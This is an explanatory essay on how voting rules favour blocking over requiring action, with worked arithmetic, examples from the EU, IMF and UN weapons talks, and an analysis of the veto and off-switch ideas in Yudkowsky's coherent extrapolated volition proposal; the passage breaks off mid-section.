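# Vetoes, mandates and status-quo bias in collective decisions

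## How a decision rule can favour blocking over requiring

A collective decision rule determines whose agreement a group needs before it can act. Many of the rules used by parliaments, company boards and treaty conferences make it easier to stop a proposal than to pass it. A single deputy could stop legislation in the old parliament of Poland-Lithuania, and any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution in the UN Security Council. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, also deliberately makes it easier to block an action than to require one. Such rules protect people from decisions that others would force on them, but they can also preserve arrangements that most members would rather end.

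A proposal's threshold is the number or share of votes it needs to pass. A veto is the power of a person or group to stop a proposal that otherwise has enough support. A mandate is a collective decision that requires someone to bring an outcome about. For example, a town council issues a mandate when it votes that the town must build a bridge. A councillor with a veto can block that decision but cannot use the veto alone to make the town build a bridge.

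The status quo is the current state of affairs, and the default is what happens if the group decides nothing. People tend to confuse the two because they usually coincide, but they differ when a law has an expiry date. The law is in force today but lapses if nobody renews it.

### The arithmetic of passing and stopping

Suppose a group has n members and a proposal needs k votes. If b members withhold their votes, at most n − b can vote yes, so the proposal fails whenever n − b is smaller than k. The smallest such b is n − k + 1, so any n − k + 1 members form a blocking coalition, meaning a group large enough, or privileged enough, to stop a proposal by withholding consent. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2021), in *Weighted voting procedure having a unique blocker*, use a test that also works when votes have unequal weight: a coalition can block if everyone outside it, voting together, would still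 lose.

Take 100 people with one vote each. At a threshold of 51, it takes 50 of them to block. At 67, it takes 34, and at 100 a single person is enough. The smallest group that can pass a proposal and the smallest that can stop it always add up to n + 1, here 101, so every vote added to the threshold takes one off the number that blockers need. (An exactly even balance needs an odd number of members. With 101 people and a threshold of 51, it takes 51 to pass and 51 to stop.)

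Headcounts understate how much each member's position changes. The sociologist James Coleman first separated a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), and Leech (2002) sets out the formulas in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*. If n members each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible voting patterns. If the proposal passes in w of them, the group's power to act is w / 2ⁿ.

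Now pick one member and count the passing patterns that would fail if this member switched from yes to no. Call that number s. The member's power to prevent action is s / w, the share of successes that this one person could have wrecked. Exactly as many failing patterns would pass if the member switched from no to yes, so the power to initiate action is s / (2ⁿ − w), the share of failures that this person could have rescued. For the 100 people above, the formulas give these values:

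| Votes needed to pass | Smallest blocking coalition | Share of patterns that pass | One member's power to prevent | One member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 46% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| 67 | 34 | 0.04% | 36% | 0.016% |
| 100 | 1 | practically zero | 100% | practically zero |

The two powers share a numerator, so the ratio of the power to prevent to the power to initiate is the number of failing patterns divided by the number of passing ones, which is the same for every member. At 51 votes the ratio is close to one. At 67 it is about 2,300, because a member's power to prevent has roughly quadrupled while the power to initiate has fallen almost to zero.

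These figures are based on the assumption that every pattern of votes is equally likely, as if members tossed coins. Real assemblies reach two-thirds far more often than once in 2,300 attempts, because members share interests and sponsors check their support before they call a vote. Leech defends the assumption as a way to describe the rule itself, before anyone knows what each member wants. Coleman likewise denied that the analysis could predict behaviour. The figures are best read as a measure of whether the rule favours blocking or requiring action.

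The formula also covers rules that favour requiring over blocking. Anyone in a building may set off the fire alarm, so the threshold is one, and by the same arithmetic all n people must hold back for the alarm to stay silent. A single person can therefore issue a mandate, but nobody has a veto. The example, which Leech takes from Coleman, shows that groups can make requiring easy when they want to.

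When the default is the status quo, a high threshold favours what already exists. If 60 of the 100 people want to replace an arrangement and the threshold is 67, the arrangement stays, even though at most 40 want to keep it. Status-quo bias, as a property of rules, is this tendency to keep an existing arrangement even when many members prefer another.

Psychologists and economists also use the phrase "status-quo bias" for a habit of individual people. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave students the same choices with and without one option framed as the current arrangement. Students were more likely to pick an option when it was framed this way, by enough to turn an even two-way contest into 59% against 41%. A later replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, found strong support for the effect in three of four scenarios. A decision rule can be biased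 towards the status quo even if nobody has this habit, since the 60 people above may all see their options clearly and still lose.

### Where the tilt comes from

A decision rule favours blocking most plainly when it sets a high threshold for everyone. An example is the main voting rule of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt EU laws. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the votes of 15 of the 27 states, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen states can therefore block by number alone. A smaller group can block if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population. Without the four-member minimum, three populous states might have been enough. This minimum shows that the designers of a rule can set the size of a blocking coalition separately from the threshold for passing a law.

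The way a rule treats abstentions also matters. Under the EU's qualified majority, an abstention has the effect of a vote against. On subjects that need unanimity, an abstention does not prevent a decision, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*. A lukewarm minister who abstains therefore helps to block a proposal under qualified majority but not under unanimity, even though unanimity is the higher threshold.

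The unanimity rule, under which a proposal passes only if no member objects, is at the far end of the scale. Its appeal rests on the idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own preferences. People judge whether they are better or worse off by comparing the proposal with some other situation, called the baseline. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that only the agreement of everyone can definitely show that a change meets this standard. Economists who refuse to weigh one person's gain against another's loss have no other test. Buchanan and Tullock also point out that under majority rule, the minority must put up with actions it cannot prevent and for which it can claim no compensation. The case for blocking power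 starts with this harm, which a veto guards against.

When votes are unequal, a threshold that applies to every member can give one of them a veto. Special decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) need 85% of the votes, and the United States can block them alone because it holds more than 15%. Leech calculates that at this threshold the United States has total power to prevent action, but its power to initiate action is close to zero, as is every other measure of power for the five largest members.

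John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the talks that created the IMF, anticipated this trade-off in 1943. The Americans then wanted a four-fifths threshold and expected to hold about a third of the votes. Keynes objected that the rule would reduce American power to change existing arrangements as much as it increased American power to block unwanted changes. It would also give other members blocking power. The gold-producing countries, for instance, might together prevent the United States from adjusting the gold value of the dollar. Keynes preferred simple majorities, but the Americans insisted on their rule. Leech attributes this to their distrust of the new institutions. A member with that worry may sensibly give up influence over a body's decisions in return for certainty that it can block those it opposes.

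India's constitution gives the central government a veto in the Goods and Services Tax Council, where it sits with the states. A decision needs three-quarters of the weighted votes. The central government always has one-third of the votes cast and the states together have two-thirds, so the states cannot pass anything without the centre. The centre cannot pass anything alone either, because it needs another five-twelfths of the total, or 62.5% of the states' combined weight. With 30 states of equal weight, it takes 19 to pass a proposal that the centre supports and 12 to block it.

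The centre has a third of the votes but needs only slightly more than a quarter to block a decision. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar count this as a defect and propose changes that would leave the centre just enough weight to block. Their complaint has some force, because the extra weight reduces the number of states the centre must win over to pass decisions it wants.

Some bodies tilt the rule by giving an objection more weight than an expression of support. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, decides by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how the chair of a working group settles a dispute by asking for objections and the reasons behind them, rather than by counting heads. A serious technical objection holds up a proposal until the group has either answered it or decided, after proper thought, that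 the flaw is worth accepting. A person who merely keeps saying no cannot block a proposal. One hundred people for and five against may therefore fall short of rough consensus, and Resnick accepts that five for and one hundred against might still amount to it.

The wording of the question changes how many objections a group has to weigh. Resnick describes a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, hears complaints, asks the same about format B, hears more, and concludes that the group is stuck. If the chair had asked whether anyone could *not live with* format A, most of the complaints might have turned out to be matters of taste.

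One simple version of such a rule counts each objection double, so that a proposal passes only if supporters outnumber objectors by more than two to one. If all 100 people in a group take a side, the result is the same as with a threshold of 67 votes. The two rules differ when some people are indifferent. If 20 people want a change, five object and 75 do not care, the proposal passes by 20 to 10 when objections count double, but falls far short of 67 votes. A high threshold in effect counts indifferent people as objectors, whereas under double counting only people who actually object can block a proposal.

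### Stopping the group and stopping the world

A veto over a group's actions is much weaker than a veto over outcomes. In Coleman's example, as Leech retells it, a stream runs past several farms, and any one farmer can pollute it without asking the others. To stop the pollution, the farmers must act together, which would probably take a majority vote. If a ban required unanimity, each farmer could veto it but could not alone stop the others from polluting. Coleman concluded that public nuisances are hard to restrain because the group has less power to act than the people who cause them.

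Buchanan and Tullock, although they favour unanimity, also start from the fact that failing to reach a collective decision can harm people, just as a decision can harm those who voted against it. Their example is an oil pool with many separate drilling rights, where each owner's pumping harms the others. If the owners fail to agree on limits, the pumping continues.

Talks in Geneva in November 2026 on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control, show how a consensus rule favours blocking. The talks took place under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules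 soon, but large arms producers such as Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. With a two-thirds threshold, 86 votes would have carried the proposal and 43 states would have been needed to stop it, whereas under consensus one was enough. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status it left open.

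That refusal blocked a treaty negotiation and had no direct effect on the weapons. Farge describes growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though activists told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that machines able to strike on their own had appeared only in select instances so far. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. All 128 states held the same formal veto. Brazil could have vetoed every draft without slowing the weapons, but the veto was valuable to states that wanted to develop them freely, because they could do so as long as no decision was made.

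The limit also applies to Russia. Some observers and former military officers told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where Russia's refusal could not block an agreement. The supporters could then write a treaty among themselves, though it would bind only the states that joined.

The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) took the point furthest, arguing that nobody can escape vulnerability to the authority of others and that a universal right of consent is impossible. In the stream example, one farmer may want the right to refuse pollution and another the right to refuse a ban on it, and no rule can guarantee both.

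Whether a rule should favour blocking therefore depends on whether the group has more reason to fear passing harmful changes or stopping useful ones. It also depends on what the rule locks in, especially if the people who benefit from a high threshold can block attempts to lower it. The same veto can protect a person completely or not at all, depending on what happens when the group does nothing.

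## How coherent extrapolated volition weighs yes and no

Parliaments and treaty conferences count the wishes their members express. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they understood more, and would act where those wishes agreed. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than any person. If programmers wrote down a list of moral principles, they would include their own mistakes, and a powerful enough AI might enforce them forever. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to program only a starting procedure, which he called the initial dynamic. The AI would use it to find out what humanity wants and could then replace it with whatever humanity preferred, perhaps a different kind of AI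 or no AI at all.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because the diamond is actually there. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. The AI uses a model of the person's mind to predict how their wishes would change under those conditions. It also predicts how people would influence one another.

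A person's wish to be better can overturn a decision even when no facts are in dispute. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

He judged how far to trust such predictions by their spread, muddle and distance, though he called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can predict is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so that distance is short. He might need long education and argument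 to accept a wish at medium distance, and he would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

### Strong minorities and weak majorities

Section 3.1 of the paper explains when the AI should act on people's extrapolated volitions. Volitions cohere when many of them agree strongly and clearly and no strong disagreement counters that agreement. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. *Influence* is anything the AI does to serve goals on which people's volitions cohere. Yudkowsky adds that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence."

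Coherent extrapolated volition weighs preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of humanity with a strong and clear preference might offset 60% whose preference is weak and muddled. He gave no formula, so the calculation below is only an illustration. Suppose the remaining 30% do not care, and let a group's force be its percentage of the population multiplied by the strength and clarity of its preference, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 60% have strength 0.2 and clarity 0.5, their force is 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6. If the 10% have 0.9 on both, their force is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1.

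One way to make coherence easier to counter is to count opposition double, as in the previous section, so that the AI acts only if support is more than twice the opposition.

| Who wants the AI to act | Support | Opposition counted once | Opposition counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak majority | 6 | 8.1, so it does not act | 16.2, so it does not act |
| The strong minority | 8.1 | 6, so it acts | 12, so it does not act |

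If 10% of humanity strongly opposes a project that 60% mildly favor, the 10% can stop it because they care more, whether or not objections count double. Double counting matters when the 10% want something done and the 60% mildly object. The 10% could then get their way if support and objections counted equally, but not if objections counted double.

### Narrow futures and distant wishes

How much agreement the AI needs also depends on how much of the future is at stake. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI needs less consensus to keep people out of a narrow "slice" of the possible future than out of a wide one, but more consensus to steer them into a narrow slice than into a wide one.

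Under both rules, the required consensus rises with the share of the future that the AI closes off. If there are 1,000 equally likely futures, ruling out one leaves 999 open, while steering humanity into one closes off the other 999. Tying consensus to that share usefully prevents people from making a demand easier to pass by rephrasing it as a prohibition. For example, asking the AI to prevent every future without a bridge requires as much consensus as asking it for the bridge.

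The paper gives no method for counting futures, so somebody has to choose one. A ban on eating meat closes off half the possibilities if one sorts futures only by whether people eat meat, but very little if one considers all the other ways lives could vary. Whoever chooses the categories could therefore change how much agreement a ban needs.

The last part of the rule concerns wishes that the AI cannot predict well or that people today would not understand. Distance, muddle and spread should all weaken a wish, but a positive wish ("do this") much faster than a negative one ("don't do that"). Yudkowsky imagines that humanity's distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for no reason anyone today could grasp. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying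 the cheesecakes that already exist.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cheesecake wish starts with a force of 80 and the AI acts on any wish with a force of at least 25. Each step of extrapolation away from the present halves the force of "make cheesecake" but reduces the force of "don't destroy cheesecake" by only a tenth.

| Steps from the present | Force of "make cheesecake" | Force of "don't destroy cheesecake" |
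|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 72 |
| 2 | 20 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 47.2 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 25.1 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 22.6 |

The positive and negative wishes start with equal force, but the ratio of negative to positive grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step, reaching about 19 after five. The positive wish drops out after two steps, while the negative one lasts for eleven. The tilt towards "no" is slight for wishes that people would readily recognise as their own and severe for wishes they cannot understand, whereas a fixed voting threshold puts the same burden on every proposal, however obvious or baffling.

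Yudkowsky defends setting a lower bar for no than for yes. He argues that people's wiser future selves should be able to warn them off something they will predictably regret. Those future selves should have to meet a much higher standard if they want people to do something specific but can't tell them why. This argument assumes that a mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken command, which may be true of some decisions but is not true of all.

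### When "no" means that the AI acts

To protect the cheesecakes, the AI would have to stop people from destroying them, so a "no" sometimes requires it to intervene. In the polluted stream example, a farmer's veto could not stop anyone from polluting, but an AI that acted on "don't pollute" would stop the polluters.

Preserving the status quo can mean intervening against the default. The cheesecakes exist now, but some people will destroy them if the AI does nothing. Since prevention needs less agreement and is allowed at a greater distance, the AI could keep existing things in place for reasons that nobody alive understands, and someone who wanted to throw out their own cheesecake would experience this as a command.

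The tilt does not always favour existing practices. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to find practices that seem normal today but that people would later regard with horror, as they now regard slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. "If we predictably scream later, the rules change now," he writes. A "don't cage chimpanzees" from a distant extrapolation would end an existing practice.

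But people who keep chimpanzees could object to the AI's interference, and their objection is also a "no". It is not obvious which "no" should have the advantage. Rae's argument against a universal right of consent applies to an AI as much as to a legislature, because the AI cannot defer both to everyone who objects to a practice and to everyone who objects to ending it. The width of the slice might decide some cases, if people could agree on how to measure it.

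The scheme treats true inaction separately. When the AI finds too much spread and muddle to tell what humanity wants, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it should keep their options open. These rules protect people from an overconfident AI but not from each other. If extrapolated volitions failed to cohere on whether to protect an unpopular group, the AI would not intervene, and the group's enemies would be free to attack.

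The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the asymmetry in chapter 13 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On his account, the AI should need less consensus to prevent a narrowly specified outcome than to funnel the future into one narrow conception of the good. He also treats prevention as something the AI does. People with different favourite dishes can still agree that food should not be toxic, so the AI could prevent food poisoning and otherwise leave the cooking to them. Bostrom summarises the rule about slices fairly, but he leaves out that distance weakens positive wishes faster than negative ones. He therefore also omits the strangest part of the original, the power of incomprehensible future selves to stop things.

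Bostrom also quotes the line that the initial dynamic should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Yudkowsky removed this asymmetry between "yes" and "no" from the initial dynamic, at least provisionally, three pages after he introduced it. A forum post, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, quotes the claim that coherence should be easier to counter than to create, but assumes that his proposal still stood roughly as written.

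### Yudkowsky's retreat

In section 3.3, Yudkowsky said that part of his essay was already obsolete. He had confused designing the initial dynamic, which was meant only to determine what humanity wants next, with describing a "Nice Place to Live", a world that people might choose to settle in afterwards. He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not make that dynamic hard to replace.

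Yudkowsky worried about inertia. The initial dynamic is the programmers' first attempt, and their errors will stay in it if changing it requires overwhelming agreement. He wanted "a sufficiently strong win" to be able to rewrite the whole dynamic without bargaining toward something like a political compromise. He was happy for people to have to compromise when they wrote rules, but not when they wrote the rules for making rules. The requirement to compromise is itself one of those higher rules, and it is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it.

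This is usually called entrenchment, which means protecting an arrangement or rule from later change, including by people who now dislike it. In the group of 100 with a threshold of 67, suppose 60 members want to lower the threshold to 51. If changing the threshold also requires 67 votes, they lose. Any 34 members can therefore block ordinary proposals and also block attempts to take that power away.

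Yudkowsky used a similar argument against an AI that would give each individual their own wish. Such an AI would spare people from being overruled, but no combination of individual wishes could redesign the way those wishes interact. He argued that a collective process can turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. This is a good reason to be wary of building everybody's veto into the first stage, but a less convincing reason to expect that a collective process will remain open to change. He guessed that the successor might contain a Bill of Rights that bound every later system forever, even if people changed their minds. In that case the first extrapolated majority would make a choice as final as one made by the programmers, though with better information.

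He hedged this retreat, saying only that the rules "might need" to allow a strong win, and he left the passage in the published paper to show that he was still working things out. He also kept using blocking powers elsewhere in the paper. He later suggested extrapolating until people's medium-distance wishes agreed and did not interfere with "long-distance vetoes", and he told programmers never to act without giving some humane higher intelligence a veto. He had not given up on making "no" easier than "yes", but he had come to doubt that this principle should govern humanity's first chance to replace what the programmers had built.

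### How much protection a minority gets

A rule that lets a strong majority change everything also lets it change the position of the minority. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people cared about niceness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might adopt a rule that anyone with computing power can use it as they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. Of the people whose wishes the AI consulted, only the 20% who care about fairness would be worse off. The majority might also disenfranchise the minority, or make sure its members grew up selfish too. "As I currently construe CEV [coherent extrapolated volition], this is a real possibility," he writes.

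Even if the initial dynamic had kept the asymmetry, a minority's power to block a majority would have depended on how strongly each side felt. In the illustrative formula with opposition counted double, 20% of people can block the other 80% only if each objector's wish has at least twice the force of each supporter's. A minority of 5% would need 9.5 times the force. If opposition counts only once, the figures are four times and 19 times. A committed majority can therefore defeat an equally committed fifth of humanity under either version.

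A later Arbital page on the same proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky edited, gives a more hopeful example. It argues that people who want to protect animals need not seize control of the AI. Most people would not gain very much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be enough to prevent it. This is consistent with the 80/20 case because the majority there wants power for itself, while the majority in the animal case is almost indifferent and the minority's feelings can easily outweigh it.

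Arbital accepts this limit. Under the heading "Selfish bastards", it describes a case in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily allow artificial people to be hurt, and would value being "God-Emperors" enough to override even a strong minority objection. The protection is thus much weaker against harms the majority strongly wants to inflict than against harms it has little interest in inflicting.

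Bostrom came to nearly the opposite conclusion about animals. If the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, he warned, an "ungenerous blocking vote" might prevent it from protecting animals or digital minds, and the result might be "morally rotten". The disagreement is about who has the blocking power. On Arbital's account, the friends of animals block people from harming animals, while on Bostrom's, people who do not want to be restrained block the AI from protecting them. Yudkowsky's rule about slices somewhat supports the friends of animals when they object to a specific cruelty, because preventing it rules out little else. A ban on every use of animals would rule out much more and would need far wider agreement.

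The animals' wishes do not count in either version. The proposal extrapolates living humans, and Arbital says that people who care about animals may have to use some of their "voting strength" to protect them. One reason it gives for excluding animals is that their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Another is that animals do not sponsor the project and cannot withdraw their support from it. The second reason explains why a project might leave animals out, but it does not show that leaving them out is fair.

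Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to discover. Before any weighing of yes and no, designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. The double weight for opposition in the example above is a decision about how to combine views, and a triple weight would produce different results from the same people. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers' early choices might have a huge effect on the future, but he hoped that different starting points would lead to the same outcome, or at least to good ones.

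Giving more weight to strong objections is also dangerous, since a few people may strongly want to hurt everyone else. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that such people could extort enormous concessions if bargaining started from a baseline in which each person had a chance of becoming dictator.

### Off switches

Yudkowsky refused to protect minorities by building rights into the initial dynamic. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. In his view, the most anyone could do without taking over the world was to appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge would return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a finished theory would require such a judge, and he warned that one would be hard to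 set up safely.

The judge can only reject the outcome, which is a much smaller power than editing it. A judge who could edit it would be ruling the world, which is why Yudkowsky wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Arbital goes further and suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, meaning rejection. The programmers would then learn only that the judge had rejected the outcome, not what it contained.

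Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery was gone. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He thinks any good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today too. A Last Judge could therefore mistake moral progress for a malfunction. Choosing somebody broad-minded reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since the broad-minded abolitionists in his example would have made the same mistake.

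Refusing to look at the future the AI predicts is also dangerous. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build such an AI and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in combat in its predicted future. Looking may tempt them to override the AI, but if they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a bug that turns their world into paperclips.

Repeated vetoes can also let a team choose the outcome, if it keeps rejecting designs until it finds one it likes. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Sixteen tries would be four bits. Bostrom likewise suggests a simple veto that a reviewer could use only a few times before the whole project ended. He adds that previewing the outcome might undo one of the proposal's attractions, because rival groups may accept an AI's verdict while each expects to win, and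 stop accepting it once they can see who loses.

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check for the case of the selfish majority. The AI first extrapolates the volition of everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates only the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, to predict whether they would accept the first result. They can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if those people had unchecked power. The contributors then get a yes-or-no vote on this fallback, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

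A veto normally gives its holder bargaining power, because others adjust their proposals to avoid it. Coherent extrapolated volition is designed to prevent this. When the AI extrapolates everyone, it removes any concern they would have about the coming check. When it extrapolates the contributors, it removes the thought that they might do better by holding out for the fallback. They are supposed to reject only an outcome too horrible to allow. If this worked, the contributors would have a safeguard that they could not use as a threat.

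Contributors would still be privileged, because they could stop a future that everyone else wanted, while people who had no part in the project could not stop one that the contributors accepted. Arbital answers that people who would act unilaterally against others cannot fairly complain when others exclude that part of them. This may justify using the fallback against selfish people. It is a weaker justification for giving contributors the first vote, because they could also reject a generous outcome that offended them.

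A Last Judge who turned down a flawed design might be leaving the world to a worse design. Yudkowsky wrote that until the AI starts for good, one can always say no, and humanity will be no worse off than before. That would be true if stopping the project left the world as it was, but he also believed that careless developers were likely to build an AI that would kill everyone, by an unknown deadline. Even after three failed tries, he thought it might be better to carry on than to "give up and let humanity perish".

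## When a higher bar for change reduces mistakes

Anyone who can stop a change can err by letting a harmful one through or by blocking a useful one. Suppose a good change benefits the group by B, a bad one harms it by L, and doing nothing has no effect. If p is the probability that the change is good, the expected gain from adopting it is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(L + B). If B and L are equal, this threshold is 0.5. If L is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9, so the group should reject changes that are probably good but less than 90% likely to be.

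Criminal trials are the usual example. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, this sets the bar for conviction at a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a paper on jury voting, describes how naturally people move from Blackstone's maxim to requiring more votes to convict. Yudkowsky is cautious about distant wishes for a similar reason: he expects a mistaken command to do more harm than a mistaken warning.

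The formula is not inherently biased toward inaction. If a good change gains nine times what a bad one loses, the bar drops to a 0.1 probability that the change is good. People treat fire alarms in roughly this way, leaving the building even when the alarm is probably false.

### Waiting for better information

A group can often put off a decision and learn more. Suppose a change has probability p of being good, and brings a benefit B if it is good and a loss L if it is bad. After a year the group will know for certain which it is, but by waiting it loses a share d of the benefit. Waiting then brings p(1 − d)B on average, because the group adopts only good changes but adopts them late. If a bad change is irreversible, adopting now beats waiting only when p exceeds L/(L + dB). With L = 9B and d = 0.1, the option to wait raises the bar from 0.9 to 0.989. The group then does better to wait on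 a change with a 95% chance of being good, though the change would be worth adopting if the vote were now or never.

If the group could repeal a bad change after a year and suffer only a tenth of the loss, the bar would return to 0.9. If it would suffer only a hundredth, the bar would be 0.47, and trying the change would be the sensible way to find out whether it worked.

Whether a group can repeal a change depends partly on its own rules. In the group of 100 with a threshold of 67, any 34 members can block a repeal, so they can keep a mistake in force after the other 66 have recognised it. A high threshold therefore makes changes harder to undo, which then looks like a reason for having a high threshold. A group that wants to be cautious without this circularity could set a lower threshold for repeal than for adoption, or give new laws an expiry date.

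Inaction can be irreversible too. For example, a species may die out while a committee waits for the next survey. In that case, d is close to one and the extra argument for waiting disappears.

### From probabilities to votes

A bar of 0.9 does not mean a threshold of 90% of the votes, at least when the members all want the same thing and disagree only about the facts.

Suppose 101 voters judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and good and bad changes are equally common. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the change is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the margin, and with k votes in favour they are 1.5 to the power 2k − 101. That gives 7.6 to one (88%) at 53 votes and 17 to one (94%) at 54. If L = 9B, the odds must exceed nine to one, so the group should require 54 votes, three more than a simple majority.

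| Votes needed | Good changes that fail | Bad changes that pass | Average cost of mistakes per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2% | 2% | 0.11B |
| 54 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.06B |
| 68 | 92% | practically none | 0.46B |

Two-thirds of 101 voters is 68, and at that threshold mistakes do four times as much harm as under simple majority. The rule blocks almost all bad changes, but it also blocks nearly all good ones, because a good change gets about 61 votes on average. A threshold of 68 would be right only if adopting a bad change were around a million times as harmful as rejecting a good one. *Referenda and Commitment* uses a similar example, in which a decision-maker may adopt an ambitious policy only if support passes a cutoff of about 85%. If voters' information is only moderately good, perhaps 60% of them will see that the policy is right, so the cutoff rules it out even though nearly everyone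 votes as their information suggests.

The margin of yes votes over no votes that a group needs doesn't grow with its size. A group of 1,001 would need 504 yes votes, barely over half, while a group of 11 would need nine. Five such voters could not reach the bar even with a unanimous yes, which would give odds of only 7.6 to one. Unequal stakes can therefore justify a large supermajority in a small committee but hardly ever in a large assembly of independent judges.

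Other assumptions also change the threshold, but only slightly. If only one proposal in ten is good, the 101 voters need 56 votes instead of 54. Sponsors may also bring a rejected proposal back. If the members judge it afresh each time, a bad proposal with a 2% chance of passing under simple majority has about a 35% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A threshold of 54 lowers that to about 8%. The risk from repeated attempts is a better argument for caution than the stakes alone, especially when the group cannot undo what it passes.

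The weak point in this argument is its assumption that voters judge independently. Suppose 99 voters belong to 11 blocs of nine, and everyone in a bloc reads the same newspaper and makes the same mistakes. The group then has only 11 independent judgements, each right 60% of the time. Nine blocs, or 81 of the 99 voters, must agree before the odds clear the bar. Requiring a very large supermajority does reduce mistakes here, because a modest one might reflect the errors of a few newspapers.

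Sometimes even requiring a unanimous vote does not protect a group well enough against a bad change. Suppose everyone relies on one report, and there is a 20% chance that it is misleading and points most of them the wrong way. Even if they all vote for the change, there is still at least a 20% chance that it is bad, which is too high if the group must be 90% sure that the change is good. The group needs a second report from someone who did not read the first.

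Some national referendums end in near ties, which suggests that voters often share errors or have conflicting interests. If a million people judged independently with 60% accuracy, about 600,000 would support a good change and about 400,000 a bad one, so a near tie would practically never happen. The arithmetic that yields 54 is therefore useful for showing what unequal stakes can and cannot justify, but it is a rather poor guide to writing a country's constitution.

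### When voters want different things

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only simple majority rule meets four conditions for choosing between two options. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must treat all voters alike (anonymity) and both options alike (neutrality). It must also respond to support, so that if an option is tied or ahead and a single voter moves towards it, that option wins.

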